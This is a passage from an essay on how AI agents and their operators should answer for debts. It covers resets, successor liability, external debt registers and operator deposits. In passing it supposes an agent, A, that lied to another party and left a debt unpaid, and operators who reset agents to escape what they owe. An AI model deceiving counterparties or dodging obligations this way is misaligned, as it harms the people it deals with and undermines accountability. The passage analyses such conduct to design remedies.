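If the operator replaces A's model with a more honest one, A's old lies become weak evidence about what A will do, and people may reasonably give it a fresh chance after testing it. But B still hasn't had the doughnut. Judging an agent's policy is different from judging what happened to the person affected, so a natural rule is that trust should depend on the agent's current policy, while whoever is answerable for what the agent did should still owe any debts that resulted.

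Without such a rule, an operator would have an incentive to reset its agent whenever the agent's debts exceeded the value of its reputation. Companies have tried to escape debts in a similar way by moving their business into a new legal entity. In the United States, a buyer of a company's assets usually doesn't take on its debts, but courts make an exception when the new company is merely the old one under another name. A similar test for agents could be whether the successor has kept its predecessor's customers, money and operator.

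A buyer who acquires an agent in good faith, without knowing what it owes, is a harder case. A public register of debts would help, because the buyer could check it before the purchase, as people check whether a house has a mortgage. The register would have to be stored outside the agent, since resetting the agent's memory would erase any debts recorded there. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, a newcomer that took over a farmer's role began with almost no belief that farmers had to pay cleaners.

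Today's agents generally own nothing, so in practice the person or company operating an agent has to pay. If that operator has gone bankrupt, B may get nothing, however good the record is. Operators could be required to pay a deposit before their agents start dealing with others, and B could claim the doughnut's price from that. A deposit would also discourage operators from cheating under new names, and honest operators would get it back, unlike the gifts that newcomers have to make.
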